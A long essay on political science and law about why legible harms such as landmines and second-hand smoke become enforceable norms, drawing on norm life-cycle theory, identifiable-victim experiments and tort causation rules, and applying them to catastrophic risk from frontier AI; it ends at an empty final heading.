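# Why Legible Harms Become Enforceable Norms, and What That Implies for Frontier AI

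## What an enforceable norm is and why some harms get one

States, courts and ordinary people punish some harms and tolerate others, and the size of a harm is a poor predictor of whether they will punish it. Political scientists study this difference through norms. A norm is a shared expectation about how people, companies or governments ought to behave, whether or not it is law. Researchers study where norms come from, how they spread, and when breaking one has consequences.

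A treaty banning anti-personnel landmines opened for signature in December 1997 and now binds 162 countries, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). MAG, a mine-clearance charity, credits the treaty with inspiring the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. In 2025, mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people on record, about 84% of them civilians. Firearms kill many times as many people every year, yet no treaty bans rifles or pistols. Alcohol kills even more, and the international temperance movement never won a worldwide rule against drinking.

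The horror of a weapon also does not determine whether states outlaw it. States outlawed gas but kept high explosives. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) cites the political scientist Richard Price, who argued that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons that states continue to use.

One candidate explanation is that some harms are more legible than others, meaning that outsiders can more easily recognise, describe and agree on them without specialist knowledge. A child losing a leg to a landmine is a legible harm. A diffuse harm is spread over many people, causes or years, so no single case stands out, as with the extra deaths that dirty air adds to a city's yearly total. The same product can cause both kinds of harm. A pedestrian killed by a drunk driver is a legible victim of alcohol, while a drinker who dies of liver disease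 after thirty years is much less of one.

### Attention, stated norms and enforcement

Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm much as their colleagues do, as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. A norm differs from a habit because it concerns what actors ought to do. They quote the political scientist James Fearon, who puts social norms in the form "Good people do (or do not do) X in situations A, B, C". Researchers can't observe an "ought" directly, so they look for evidence of it, such as disapproval of breaches and attempts to justify them. When the United States gave reasons for keeping mines in South Korea, Finnemore and Sikkink took this as a sign that it recognised the new norm against them, since otherwise it would have had nothing to justify. By this test, a norm can exist even when behaviour hasn't changed.

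"Norm" is a neutral term. Slavery rested on norms too, and many people who owned no slaves thought it proper. Hall, Reiners and colleagues (2025) point out in *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy* that campaigners for very different causes now use much the same methods. One of their examples is CitizenGo, a conservative campaigning organisation with 18 million members, which copied the online tactics of progressive groups.

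An enforceable norm is one whose breach people can identify and regularly penalise, through the law or through social consequences such as a lost reputation. Discussions of norms often conflate attention to a harm, a stated norm against it, and enforcement of that norm, though a harm can easily get attention without a stated norm against it, or have a stated norm that goes unenforced.

Large harms can go without attention for decades. Bob (2009), in *New human rights issues*, gives the example of the Dalits, once called Untouchables, who number about 160 million in India and 90 million elsewhere. The main international human rights organisations long neglected their situation. Bob also points to rights that states have written into conventions but that still attract little money or notice. These stated norms have very little practical effect until somebody revives them.

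Even a famous norm can be weakly enforced. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have recently left the landmine treaty, citing regional security. Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, which its text does not allow, as ABC News reported. Russia, which never joined, uses mines widely. Outsiders can tell fairly easily what happened in each case, but punishing anyone for it is harder. The departing states gave public reasons, which by Finnemore and Sikkink's test means that the norm survives in some form. Still, a norm is much weaker if governments can set it aside by giving a reason.

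Price (2003), in *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, sets out both sides of the debate over whether a norm without enforcement is worth having. Defenders of weak treaties say that they establish a norm which may grow stronger over time, and that campaigners can later hold governments to words they have already accepted. Critics reply that governments learn from such treaties not to take international law seriously. Price notes that weak framework treaties on the environment have often led to stricter agreements, but nobody knows how often, because researchers have paid too little attention to the weak norms that faded away. More than twenty years later, Hall and colleagues still list the domestic implementation of international norms among the areas that need more study, which suggests that scholars know less about how norms are enforced than about how they are written.

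### Which issues campaigns win on

*Activists beyond Borders* (1998), by Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, makes the best-known claim about the harms themselves. It argues that transnational advocacy networks, in which activists, charities, journalists and sympathetic officials work across borders for a shared cause, do best on two kinds of issue. One is bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people, especially when a short causal chain leads to whoever is responsible. The other is legal equality of opportunity, such as women's right to vote.

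A causal chain is short when few steps separate an act from an injury, as when a policeman's beating breaks a prisoner's ribs. The chain is longer when a lender demands budget cuts, a government then closes clinics, and a child dies of an illness that a clinic might have treated. The child's death is the worse outcome, but a defender of the lender can dispute every step. Keck and Sikkink argued that campaigns against bodily harm work so well across borders because nearly all cultures, though they interpret such harm differently, have some idea of human dignity that it offends.

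Their evidence was a set of case studies, from the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage to modern work on human rights, rainforests and violence against women. Temperance is perhaps the most telling comparison. Many of the people who organised against slavery and for suffrage also organised against drink, and Finnemore and Sikkink describe that campaign as similar and powerful, but it failed to win over enough countries. Since the organisers and their methods were much alike, the difference plausibly lay in the issue, because a drinker looks like someone who harms himself. Finnemore and Sikkink add that norms against smoking and drinking suddenly grew stronger once people learned about second-hand smoke and the damage that alcohol does to a fetus. Smoking had been killing smokers all along, and they suggest that the discovery of innocent victims might explain the change.

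This evidence is only suggestive, because Keck and Sikkink chose campaigns whose outcomes they already knew rather than a random sample of harms. Critics have long complained that research of this kind neglects failures, though Price thinks the complaint is overdone and credits Keck and Sikkink with having looked at some. Bob points out a different limitation, which is that in most of the success stories the offender is a state, the offence involves death, torture or discrimination, and the victims appeal to a standard that the world already accepts. Such cases show more about how people use an existing norm than about how a harm without one acquires it. Other critics argue that networks and interests matter more than the issue itself.

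Guns cause bodily harm, often to innocent people, and the causal chain from shot to wound is very short. Yet pistols have not been banned by international treaty as anti-personnel landmines have, so these features are not enough to produce such a norm.

### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink contributed a model of how norms develop, which they call a life cycle, with three stages: emergence, a rapid spread that they call a cascade, and internalisation. Different people and motives drive each stage.

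Norms emerge because people work to establish them. Finnemore and Sikkink call these people norm entrepreneurs, and their example is Henry Dunant of Geneva, who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and went on to help found the Red Cross. Commanders then treated captured medics and their supplies as spoils of war, and Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade them that armies should spare medical staff. Norm entrepreneurs act mainly from empathy, altruism or belief in the idea. They also need an organisation that can gather information and put it before the press and decision makers. They rely on persuasion because they can rarely force a powerful state to do anything.

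A norm moves from emergence to cascade when it gains a critical mass of supporters. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at about a third of all states and say that norms rarely tip earlier. Their main case is women's suffrage. It took more than eighty years from the Seneca Falls meeting of 1848 for twenty states, then roughly a third of the total, to give women the vote, and each acted under strong pressure from its own suffrage movement. About forty-eight more followed in the two decades after 1930, including some where nobody at home was demanding it. Support for the landmine ban grew much faster, from about sixty states in May 1997 to more than 120 that December.

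Support for a norm depends on more than the number of states behind it, because some states matter more than others. A "critical state" is one without which the norm would fail in its purpose. Britain and France made landmines, so a promise from either was worth more than one from a country that had none. Moral standing also adds weight to a state's support, and South Africa had a great deal of it under Nelson Mandela.

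Writing a norm into treaties and the rules of international organisations usually helps it reach the tipping point. A written rule clarifies what counts as a violation, which is often disputed, and sets out how states should coordinate disapproval and sanctions. Finnemore and Sikkink cite the near-universal sanctions on Iraq after the Gulf War, which they think governments could not have organised without established rules on chemical and biological weapons. But written rules are not strictly necessary, since women's suffrage cascaded with hardly any international rules behind it.

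During the cascade, governments adopt the norm for reasons that have little to do with the original argument for it. They want other states to regard them as legitimate, partly because their own citizens judge them by what foreigners say. They also want to belong, and their leaders want to be well thought of. States that have already adopted the norm appeal to these motives with praise and criticism, and sometimes add material rewards and penalties.

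Internalisation is the last stage, if a norm reaches it. People stop debating the norm and follow it out of habit, and professions teach it to their new members. Hardly anyone now questions whether women should vote, for example.

The model describes its main cases well but is much weaker as a forecast. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that when they wrote, nobody had a theory of why norms tip or a way to predict where and when one would. The figure of one third is a pattern from past cases, and many norms never reach it. The model's stages also run in only one direction, but the recent departures from the landmine treaty show that states can abandon a norm long after it has cascaded.

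### From a harm to a punished breach

The life cycle counts the states that have accepted a norm. It has less to say about the harm, and about what has to happen before anyone can punish a particular act. Following the harm instead of the states gives a chain of five links:

1. Outsiders see a victim.
2. They blame a particular actor. This takes attribution, which means showing that this actor caused this harm.
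3. Campaigners extend a rule that people already accept. Price calls this grafting.
4. Those who would do the punishing agree on what counts as a breach.
5. Someone detects breaches and makes the offender pay.

The harm from second-hand smoke is easy to turn into an enforceable norm. The victim is identifiable, such as a waiter or a child with asthma, and the smoker is clearly to blame. Nearly everyone already accepts that people should not injure bystanders for their own pleasure. Once a law bans smoking indoors, anyone in a restaurant can see when someone breaks it and call the manager.

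A norm against guns stalls at a later stage, when states must agree on what counts as a breach, which may be why a theory that looks only at victims and blame has trouble explaining guns. The rule against murder already covers shootings, but it prohibits the killing rather than the weapon. Police forces and armies carry the same pistols and rifles that murderers use, so possession alone cannot be the breach, and states do not agree on what else would be. A total ban on one type of mine leaves less room to dispute what counts as a breach.

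Legibility could matter at every link, because each depends on agreement among people who did not witness the harm. Donors and voters have to recognise the victim, and foreign ministries have to agree on what offence the event was. The harder a harm is to describe, the more chances people have to disagree, or to claim that they do. The links need not come in this order, and a harm can pass four of them and stall at the fifth.

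### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI contributes to mass death, comparable damage or a lasting loss of human control.

On its face, this risk does badly at every link. The catastrophe has not happened, so there are no victims to photograph or name. If it did happen, the blame might fall on the company that trained the model, whoever modified or deployed it, the user, or the government that allowed them all to go ahead. Existing rules on murder, weapons and unsafe products each seem to cover only part of the problem. Experts disagree about which capability, or how much computing power, makes a model dangerous, so it is hard to define a breach. The work also happens inside data centres, where an inspector outside could see the building and its cooling equipment but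 not what the computers were doing.

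## How a visible victim turns harm into a public wrong

If an earthquake brings down a block of flats, people call it a tragedy. If they then learn that the builder knowingly used weak concrete, they call the same deaths a crime and want someone punished, because they now know that somebody wronged the victims.

### Victim, agent and act

The theory of dyadic morality tries to explain this change. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) proposed that people judge very different acts, from murder to cheating, with a single mental template, a dyad (pair) in which an agent intends harm and a "patient" suffers it. Schein and Gray (2017), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, likewise define harm as damage that an intentional agent causes to a vulnerable patient. An earthquake alone has victims but no agent. The builder adds one, and the concrete connects him to the people in the flats. The match is imperfect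 because he knew what he was doing but didn't mean to kill anyone.

Even when an act has an agent and a victim, people condemn it only if it also breaks a norm. Nobody objects when a surgeon cuts someone open, because surgery breaks no norm. According to Schein and Gray, people condemn an act more strongly the more it violates a norm, the worse it makes them feel and the more harm they perceive in it. *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, a defence of the theory from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes the judgement as a comparison between the act and the template of an agent harming a victim. The closer the match, the firmer the verdict. A stabbing matches much better than smoke from ten thousand chimneys, even if the smoke kills more people. Smoking became a closer match once people knew about second-hand smoke, because it then had victims other than the smoker.

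In an essay for SPSP, critics of the theory question whether all of morality can be reduced to harm. They defend pluralist accounts such as moral foundations theory, which treats loyalty and purity as separate moral concerns. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, a leading pluralist, holds that harm matters to only a fraction of moral judgements and that people often cite it to justify a verdict they have already reached. Defenders reply in The Psychologist that people use the template both to detect harm and to fill it in where it seems absent. That reply makes the theory harder to refute, because a moral judgement with no apparent victim no longer counts against it.

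States have punished blasphemy and flag-burning without pointing to an injured person, so a rule can exist without a visible victim. But even if Haidt is right, campaigners have good reason to look for a victim. They have to justify a new rule to strangers who may not share their ideas of loyalty or purity, and people tend to justify rules by appealing to harm.

### One victim or many

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1968 that the death of a particular person stirs feelings that mostly vanish when the death is statistical. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect. The effect is hard to test because a name or a photograph also reveals the victim's sex, age or looks, and people may be responding to those.

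Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided the problem by telling participants nothing about the victim. They gave 76 students ten dollars each, then took the money back from half of them, chosen by lot. Each student who kept the money could share it with one who had lost it. Students who drew their partner's number before deciding how much to share gave $3.42 on average, and those who drew it afterwards gave $2.12.

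The same researchers then paid 234 people at shopping centres and the airport in Pittsburgh five dollars each to complete an unrelated survey. Each person also received a letter asking for money to house a needy family. People gave an average of $2.93 when the letter said the charity had already chosen the family from a list, and $2.33 when it said the charity would choose later. The difference was only just statistically significant.

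*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports better-known experiments that described the victim in much more detail. In one, researchers paid 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus five dollars each and asked them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some read figures about hunger in Africa and gave $1.17 on average. Others saw a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and gave $2.83. The researchers first told half the participants that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. This lesson cut gifts to Rokia to $1.36 but hardly changed gifts to the statistical victims. In another experiment, with 159 people, adding the statistics to Rokia's story cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. Thinking about the numbers seemed to make people give less to Rokia without making them give more to other victims.

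These results shaped much charity advertising but have not held up well. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, point out that Rokia's appeal differed from the statistical one in several ways at once. It had a picture and a story, it concerned only a child, and it explained how the money would help her. They wrote matching appeals about one girl and about many girls, showed them to 1,085 Americans with or without pictures, and found no difference in feelings or donations. Participants pledged money they might win in a draw, which may be a weaker test than giving away cash in hand.

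Hart and colleagues also cite a 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley, which found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. A correlation of that size would account for about 0.25 per cent of the variation in how much people help. Lee and Feeley found the effect mainly in particular conditions, such as a photograph of a single poor child who bore little responsibility for being in need. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the Rokia research, by Maier and colleagues (2024), who found no effect. When they reanalysed the studies in Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis to allow for journals' preference for positive results, the average correlation fell to 0.002.

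Some later work is more favourable. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, found that people gave more to identified victims if experimenters had put the donors in a bad mood, but not if the donors were in a good mood. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis covering 13,259 people, found that people help less as the number of victims grows. Still, singling out one victim probably does little to increase donations on average, and a campaign should not count on it.

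This conclusion is narrow because nearly all these experiments compare one way of presenting victims with another. Someone who reads that three million children in Malawi are short of food already knows that there are victims. The experimenters also showed every participant an appeal, so they could not measure whether a victim draws attention to a neglected harm. There is little evidence on that question, but Hart and colleagues cite research which found that telling a news story through one person made little difference to whether readers commented on it, liked it or shared it.

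### Support for rules and punishments

Experiments on charity are at best indirect evidence about norms. A donor can help Rokia without thinking that anybody wronged her, but a person who supports a new criminal offence has to accept that some kind of conduct deserves a penalty.

In experiments on policy, however, focusing on a single victim sometimes produces less support. Hart and colleagues describe studies by the political scientist Shanto Iyengar in which Americans supported welfare more after seeing poverty presented as a national problem than after seeing one poor person. In Hart's earlier work, readers supported climate policies more when a news story described the danger to many polar bears rather than one. The 2018 experiments measured policy support alongside donations and found no difference in either direction.

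Stories about victims do seem to raise support for a bill, compared with mentioning no victim at all. *The power of victim narrative* (Reed et al., 2026) reports experiments in which people voted on a proposed bill. In two of them, people were more likely to approve the bill when it included a victim's name and story than when it contained only the policy. A third experiment separated the name from the story, and only the story raised support. *Why Laws Named After Tragedies Win Public Support* (UTEP, 2026), a press release from Reed's university, puts the total at more than 670 participants and credits sympathy for the effect. The experiments only partly support that explanation. Sympathy appeared to account for the effect in the second experiment, but in the third it rose without explaining the extra votes.

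Socia (2022), in *Driving Public Support*, ran a similar test on 1,000 American adults, using a bill against driving while holding a phone. One group read that the bill responded to recent accidents. Eight other groups read that it was named after a pedestrian killed by a driver who was checking email, with the pedestrian's race, sex and age varying between groups. The named versions raised the odds of strong support by about 60% and support for punishing offenders by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Since these versions also told the victim's story, the name itself may have had little effect, as Reed and colleagues found.

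These results suggest that a victim's story can win votes for a rule, but that one victim is no more persuasive than many. The presence of an offender may also matter. The distracted driver is plainly at fault, whereas a profile of a poor person shows no obvious culprit, and Hart and colleagues note that such portrayals can lead audiences to hold that person responsible. Showing a victim without a visible offender could therefore weaken the case for a rule.

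Evidence on whether a visible offender increases punishment is less settled. Small and Loewenstein (*The Devil You Know*, 2005) found that people punished identified wrongdoers more harshly than unidentified ones, even when identification provided no meaningful information, and that anger accounted for the difference. But *Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*, a plan for a later experiment, describes the existing results as mixed and notes that identification sometimes helps the offender.

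Even when a victim moves the public, somebody usually has to have a rule ready. *What's in a Name?*, an analysis of American laws named after victims, concludes that lawmakers mostly use the names to pass measures they already wanted.

### Why advocates choose innocent victims

Advocates can rarely publicise everyone a harm affects, so they tend to choose people nobody could blame. Carpenter (2005) studied this choice among organisations that try to protect civilians in war, in *Women, Children and Other Vulnerable Groups*. In 1999 UN secretary-general Kofi Annan told the Security Council that men had been the main victims of summary executions in several recent wars. That same year the council's president condemned attacks on civilians, "especially women, children and other vulnerable groups".

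The laws of war protect people according to what they do. Anyone who takes no direct part in the fighting is a civilian, including a healthy man of twenty-five. "Women and children" is a poor substitute for that test because it includes some female and child soldiers and leaves out civilian men. Carpenter cites an estimate that armed forces mobilise only about a fifth of the world's men of military age. Civilian men of that age usually run the greatest risk of massacre, and they also face forced recruitment and arbitrary detention.

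Many of the advocates Carpenter interviewed knew about the distortion but used the phrase because they believed that armed groups, journalists, donors and allies in the women's movement would respond better to it. They judged that getting civilians onto the international agenda, and getting aid workers through to them, justified the distortion, although some had begun to question this. Carpenter worries that fighters who hear the message may conclude that any man of fighting age is a fair target. The women and children also become more vulnerable when the men go missing. Framing that increases support for a norm can therefore also give a less accurate picture of who is breaking it.

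Audiences may be less predictable than the interviewed advocates believe. In Socia's experiment, bills named after children did no better than bills named after adults. Among the named bills, those named after a black woman drew the most support and those named after a white woman, the supposed ideal victim, drew the least. Socia ran the survey in August 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests, and suspects the protests influenced the answers. If so, the public's idea of a sympathetic victim can shift with events.

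### A harm that has not happened yet

Climate change has victims, but many people don't experience it as a wrong. *Climate change and moral judgement* (Markowitz and Shariff, 2012) gives six reasons: it is abstract and complex, nobody intends it, people resist feeling guilty about it, uncertainty encourages wishful thinking, it has become politically divisive, and its victims seem far away in time and place. A future AI catastrophe that killed or endangered everyone would face some of these obstacles but not others.

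The risk of an AI catastrophe is probably more abstract than climate change, because people can film floods and heatwaves but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. The risk is also more uncertain, since there is no past case from which to estimate the odds, and anyone who wants to believe the danger is small can easily find an expert who agrees.

The lack of intent is a problem for both climate change and AI, but a smaller one for AI. Hardly any AI developer wants a catastrophe, so the act fits the dyadic template poorly. But only a few companies train the most capable models, whereas billions of people burn fuel. If those companies go ahead knowing the danger, they look more like the builder with the weak concrete than like an ordinary motorist. Guilt should also matter less for AI. A campaign against emissions implicates people who drive and fly, while someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe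 is unlikely to feel accused of endangering humanity, though the people who build the models have more reason to be defensive.

Whether a harm becomes politically divisive depends less on the harm itself than on who takes up the cause. A danger to everyone doesn't begin as one party's issue, but it can become one, as climate change did.

A universal catastrophe differs most in the distance of its victims, who would include the listener, the listener's children and every group the listener belongs to. Hart and colleagues found much stronger policy support for needy mothers in the United States than for those in Kenya, which suggests that nearness matters to Americans even when the number of victims doesn't. Small and Loewenstein also review evidence that people care more about a given number of deaths when the dead make up a larger share of their group, so that a hundred deaths from a disease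 seem a calamity in a group of a hundred but not in a whole country. A catastrophe that killed everyone would have the highest share possible. It is unknown whether the pattern holds for eight billion people, and it may add little to concern about a danger that listeners consider remote or unlikely.

If the catastrophe killed everyone, no onlookers would be left to pity the victims or punish whoever was responsible. People who want a rule in advance must find visible victims in smaller harms, then persuade others that those harms are connected to the catastrophe.

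## How blame is attached to a particular actor

Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation used to assume they would have trouble breathing after ten years on the job. The dust had injured them, but as long as they saw breathlessness as part of the work, they blamed nobody for it.

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) uses these workers to illustrate how an injury becomes a legal dispute. People first name the injury by recognising that an experience has harmed them, as the workers did once they saw their condition as a disease. They then blame someone else, such as their employer or the manufacturer of the insulation, and believe that a remedy is possible. Next, they make a claim by asking that party for the remedy. If the party refuses or stalls, there is a dispute.

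According to Felstiner and colleagues, most injuries never reach the stage of blame, often because people don't notice they have been injured. They suspected that naming matters more than any later step. This is hard to test, since a researcher who asks workers about their symptoms may prompt them to notice the illness. In *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981) objected that the stages are indistinct. Asbestosis supports their objection, because a worker who learns the name of the disease also learns which material caused it.

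A person who lives downwind of a nuclear test site can know that she has cancer without knowing whether the radiation caused it. Until she knows the cause, she can't blame anyone for it, and the people responsible for the radiation may control the information she needs to find out.

### From accident to neglect or intent

Before people blame anyone, they need an account of why the harm happened. In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, Stone (2022, first published 1989) sorts such accounts into accident, intent, inadvertence and mechanism. An accident is a matter of fate or luck, like a hurricane. Intent means somebody knowingly caused the harm. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter on Stone's scheme, gives the example of cigarette manufacturers who kept selling after they had evidence that smoking was harmful. Inadvertence covers deliberate acts with unintended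 results, including the results of carelessness. Mechanism means people act through something without a will of its own, such as a machine or an official who applies the rules by rote.

If a harm is a pure accident, there is nobody to regulate. Campaigners therefore try to show that somebody could have prevented the harm, while the people they accuse often insist that it was bad luck. With the collapsed flats, the government would have a reason to inspect building sites if the builder had been careless, and prosecutors would have someone to charge if the builder had known the concrete was weak.

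Mechanical stories, which attribute a harm to a machine, make blame harder to predict because people may blame the machine's designer or no one. In 2018 Hawaii mistakenly warned residents of an incoming ballistic missile. Human error caused the false alarm, but officials blamed the delay in correcting it on a flaw in the alert system.

Some people also blame AI systems. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in imaginary cases, including one in which a cloned voice made a fake kidnapping convincing. The participants divided fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself, and 36% assigned some to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

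In between 27% and 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user instead of to the company. The range is wide because it depends on how one calculates the shift. The participants also never deliberated together, as a real jury would. Still, a company could benefit if jurors first blame the AI for a harm.

### Jamieson's stolen bicycle

The philosopher Dale Jamieson uses a stolen bicycle to show how blame weakens as a harm moves away from the simplest case. *The Temporal and Spatial Scales of Global Climate Change* (Callicott, 2011) traces the example to a 2007 book chapter. *Climate Change as a three part ethical problem* (Kingston) quotes a later version, which starts with Jack stealing Jill's bicycle. In this simplest case, Jack acts deliberately, and Jill lives nearby and misses the bicycle at once.

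Suppose instead that Jack is one of many strangers who, without any agreement, each take one part of Jill's bicycle. Jill loses just as much, but Jack took only a pedal. Or suppose that he acts alone and takes one part from each of many bicycles, including hers. He may take as much as an ordinary thief, but each owner loses only one part.

In one variation, Jack and Jill live on different continents. Jack orders a used bicycle from a shop, which sets off a chain of events that ends with Jill losing hers. In another, Jack lives several centuries before Jill and uses up materials that bicycle makers will need, so Jill can never have a bicycle.

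Jamieson finally combines all these changes. Jack and many strangers, acting independently, start a chain of events that prevents a large number of future people in another part of the world from ever having bicycles. He thinks this case most resembles climate change, and that some people lose the sense of a moral wrong altogether.

The example changes more than Jamieson's labels suggest. When Jack orders from a shop or uses up raw materials, he is no longer stealing, so part of the blame may fade because he no longer means to take anything from anyone. The example is also a thought experiment, so it shows only how readers react to it. Kingston cites a survey of American undergraduates in which 23% of those who accepted that people affect the climate said it was not an ethical or moral issue, so most of them apparently still saw one.

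Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, objects that the last bicycle case leaves out much of what makes climate change wrong. People in a hotter world suffer injuries, which are worse than going without a bicycle. Rich people don't need their luxury emissions to live well, some of the victims already live near the emitters, and the citizens of developed countries have a consistent pattern of high emissions, unlike unconnected strangers. Kingston finds these objections only partly successful. But each restores a feature that Jamieson had removed, which suggests how an advocate might strengthen blame.

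Abolitionists similarly connected sugar buyers to slavery. Jamieson (2015), in *Responsibility and Climate Change*, quotes a 1791 pamphlet in which William Fox told British readers that they consumed "two ounces of human flesh" with every pound of slave-grown sugar. Fox made the connection between buying sugar and slavery feel direct, even to a London shopper who had never met a slave.

Jamieson also proposes assigning responsibility without tracing the causal chain. On this view, an agent is responsible for a bad state of affairs if the agent could significantly reduce it without excessive burden. That would put much more responsibility on companies, which he thinks the climate debate has neglected. This is a good reason to demand that a company act, but it is less useful to someone seeking compensation, because a court will normally want to know what the company did to her.

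### What a claimant has to prove

Under tort law, injured people can sue those who harmed them. A claimant who alleges carelessness generally has to show that the defendant breached a duty of care owed to her and that the breach caused her injury. To decide causation, courts usually apply the but-for test, asking whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If a driver runs a red light and hits a pedestrian who would otherwise have crossed safely, running the light is a but-for cause of the pedestrian's injury.

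In American civil courts, the claimant has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. A witness or a video can often show this after a road accident. It is harder to show that a chemical caused a tumour, because nobody can watch it happen and most cancers look the same whatever caused them.

Courts then turn to statistics about groups. The relative risk, or RR, is the rate of a disease among people exposed to a substance divided by the rate among similar people who were not. For every case that would have occurred anyway, the exposed group has RR cases, of which RR − 1 are extra. The probability that the exposure caused any one case is therefore:

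**Probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR**

Suppose a factory's emissions raise the number of cancers from 10 to 15 per 100,000 people. The relative risk is 15/10, or 1.5, and the probability of causation is 0.5/1.5, or one third. The factory caused five of every fifteen cancers, but nobody can tell which five. If all fifteen patients sue on this evidence, they all lose, because each has only a one-in-three chance of being among the five. In a region of ten million people, the factory would cause 500 cancers and owe no damages for them.

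The probability that an exposure caused a given person's illness passes one half only when the relative risk passes two. In 1995 a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and held that claimants who relied on population studies needed a relative risk above two. The rule can also make defendants pay too much. If a factory raised cancers from 10 to 25 per 100,000 people, the probability would be 60%, and all 25 patients could win, though 10 would have had cancer anyway.

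The formula's limits matter in a close case. It gives an average for a group, but a particular claimant may have had a heavier exposure or a family history of the disease. It also relies on a study's relative risk, and a figure of 1.5 may reflect chance or another difference between the groups, such as smoking.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out that an exposure may bring forward a cancer that a person would have developed later, so that she loses years of healthy life but the lifetime total of cases stays the same. If the factory had hastened the ten background cancers as well as causing five new ones, it would have harmed all fifteen patients, but there would still be only five extra cases. The formula can then greatly understate the probability that the exposure harmed a claimant.

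It is hard to link a general cause to a single event. *Climate Perceptions*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Jamieson's book on climate change, quotes him saying that asking whether climate change caused a particular hurricane is like asking whether a baseball player's batting average caused a base hit. The average clearly has something to do with the hit, but neither "yes" nor "no" is a good answer, though a court asked about the hurricane would have to give one.

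### How courts and scientists have relaxed the test

Sometimes a claimant can prove what injured her but not who made it. Judith Sindell's mother took DES, a synthetic hormone, during pregnancy, and Sindell developed tumours as an adult. About 200 companies had sold the drug, and after so many years she could not identify which one had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made those pills.

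This approach, called market-share liability, suited DES because every company sold essentially the same drug and so created a similar risk per pill. American courts have mostly refused to extend it to products that vary between makers. It also doesn't help the cancer patients near the factory, who know who released the chemical but can't show that it made them ill.

Regulators can avoid that difficulty by making the exposure itself the breach. American employers must keep asbestos in workplace air below 0.1 fibres per cubic centimetre, averaged over eight hours. An inspector who measures more than that can cite the employer even if no worker is ill.

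Climate scientists have tried to make causation easier to prove. They use models to compare the chance of an extreme event in the present climate with its chance in a world without human emissions. The ratio is a relative risk, which they put into the same formula that epidemiologists use. In 2004 Peter Stott and two colleagues estimated that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of a summer as hot as Europe's in 2003. That would just about satisfy a court that required a relative risk of two, but the estimate covers humanity's combined influence rather than any one defendant's share.

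Suing one emitter also requires linking the harm to that emitter's share of emissions. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer who lives below a glacial lake, asked the German energy company RWE to pay less than half a per cent of the cost of flood protection, in line with its share of historical emissions. In 2025 a court in Hamm, Germany, accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable for such costs. But it rejected his claim because it put the chance of a flood reaching his house within thirty years at about 1%.

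American federal courts are also reluctant to award damages for a harm that has not yet happened. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to outside businesses could claim damages for the false alerts. The majority did not count the risk that somebody would see the other 6,332 people's alerts as an injury.

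The majority accepted that a serious and imminent risk can justify an order to stop the conduct. The ruling also concerns only who may sue in federal court, so state courts can hear suits that federal courts cannot. But it makes a federal damages claim very hard to bring against a company that took a grave risk and, by luck, caused no harm.

### Why liability fits a catastrophe badly

Nobody can calculate a relative risk for an AI catastrophe, because there are no past cases to count and no comparison group. Estimates of the danger have to come from expert judgement and tests of models, which a defendant can easily dispute. The cause might be clear after a catastrophe, particularly if one company's model had acted alone, but by then deterrence would have failed.

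The cause might also be unclear because many parties could share the blame. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a design choice when companies do not publish full information about how they manage risks. Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) points out that the responsible parties may be in different countries, and that a catastrophe could exceed any one state's capacity to compensate the victims.

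Under joint and several liability, a tort victim can collect everything the defendants owe from any one of them. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 loss that is 1% the victim's fault, 1% a rich defendant's and 98% a poor defendant's. The victim can recover $99,000 from the rich defendant alone. They suggest applying the rule to those who deploy or use generative AI carelessly, so that victims lose less when jurors shift blame to a user who can't pay.

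Liability deters harm only if somebody has enough money to pay the compensation. In Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil considers an AI system that kills a million people. The compensation would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the company would have no financial reason to care whether its system might kill two million instead. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to pay what it might owe.

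### Weil's remedy and its critics

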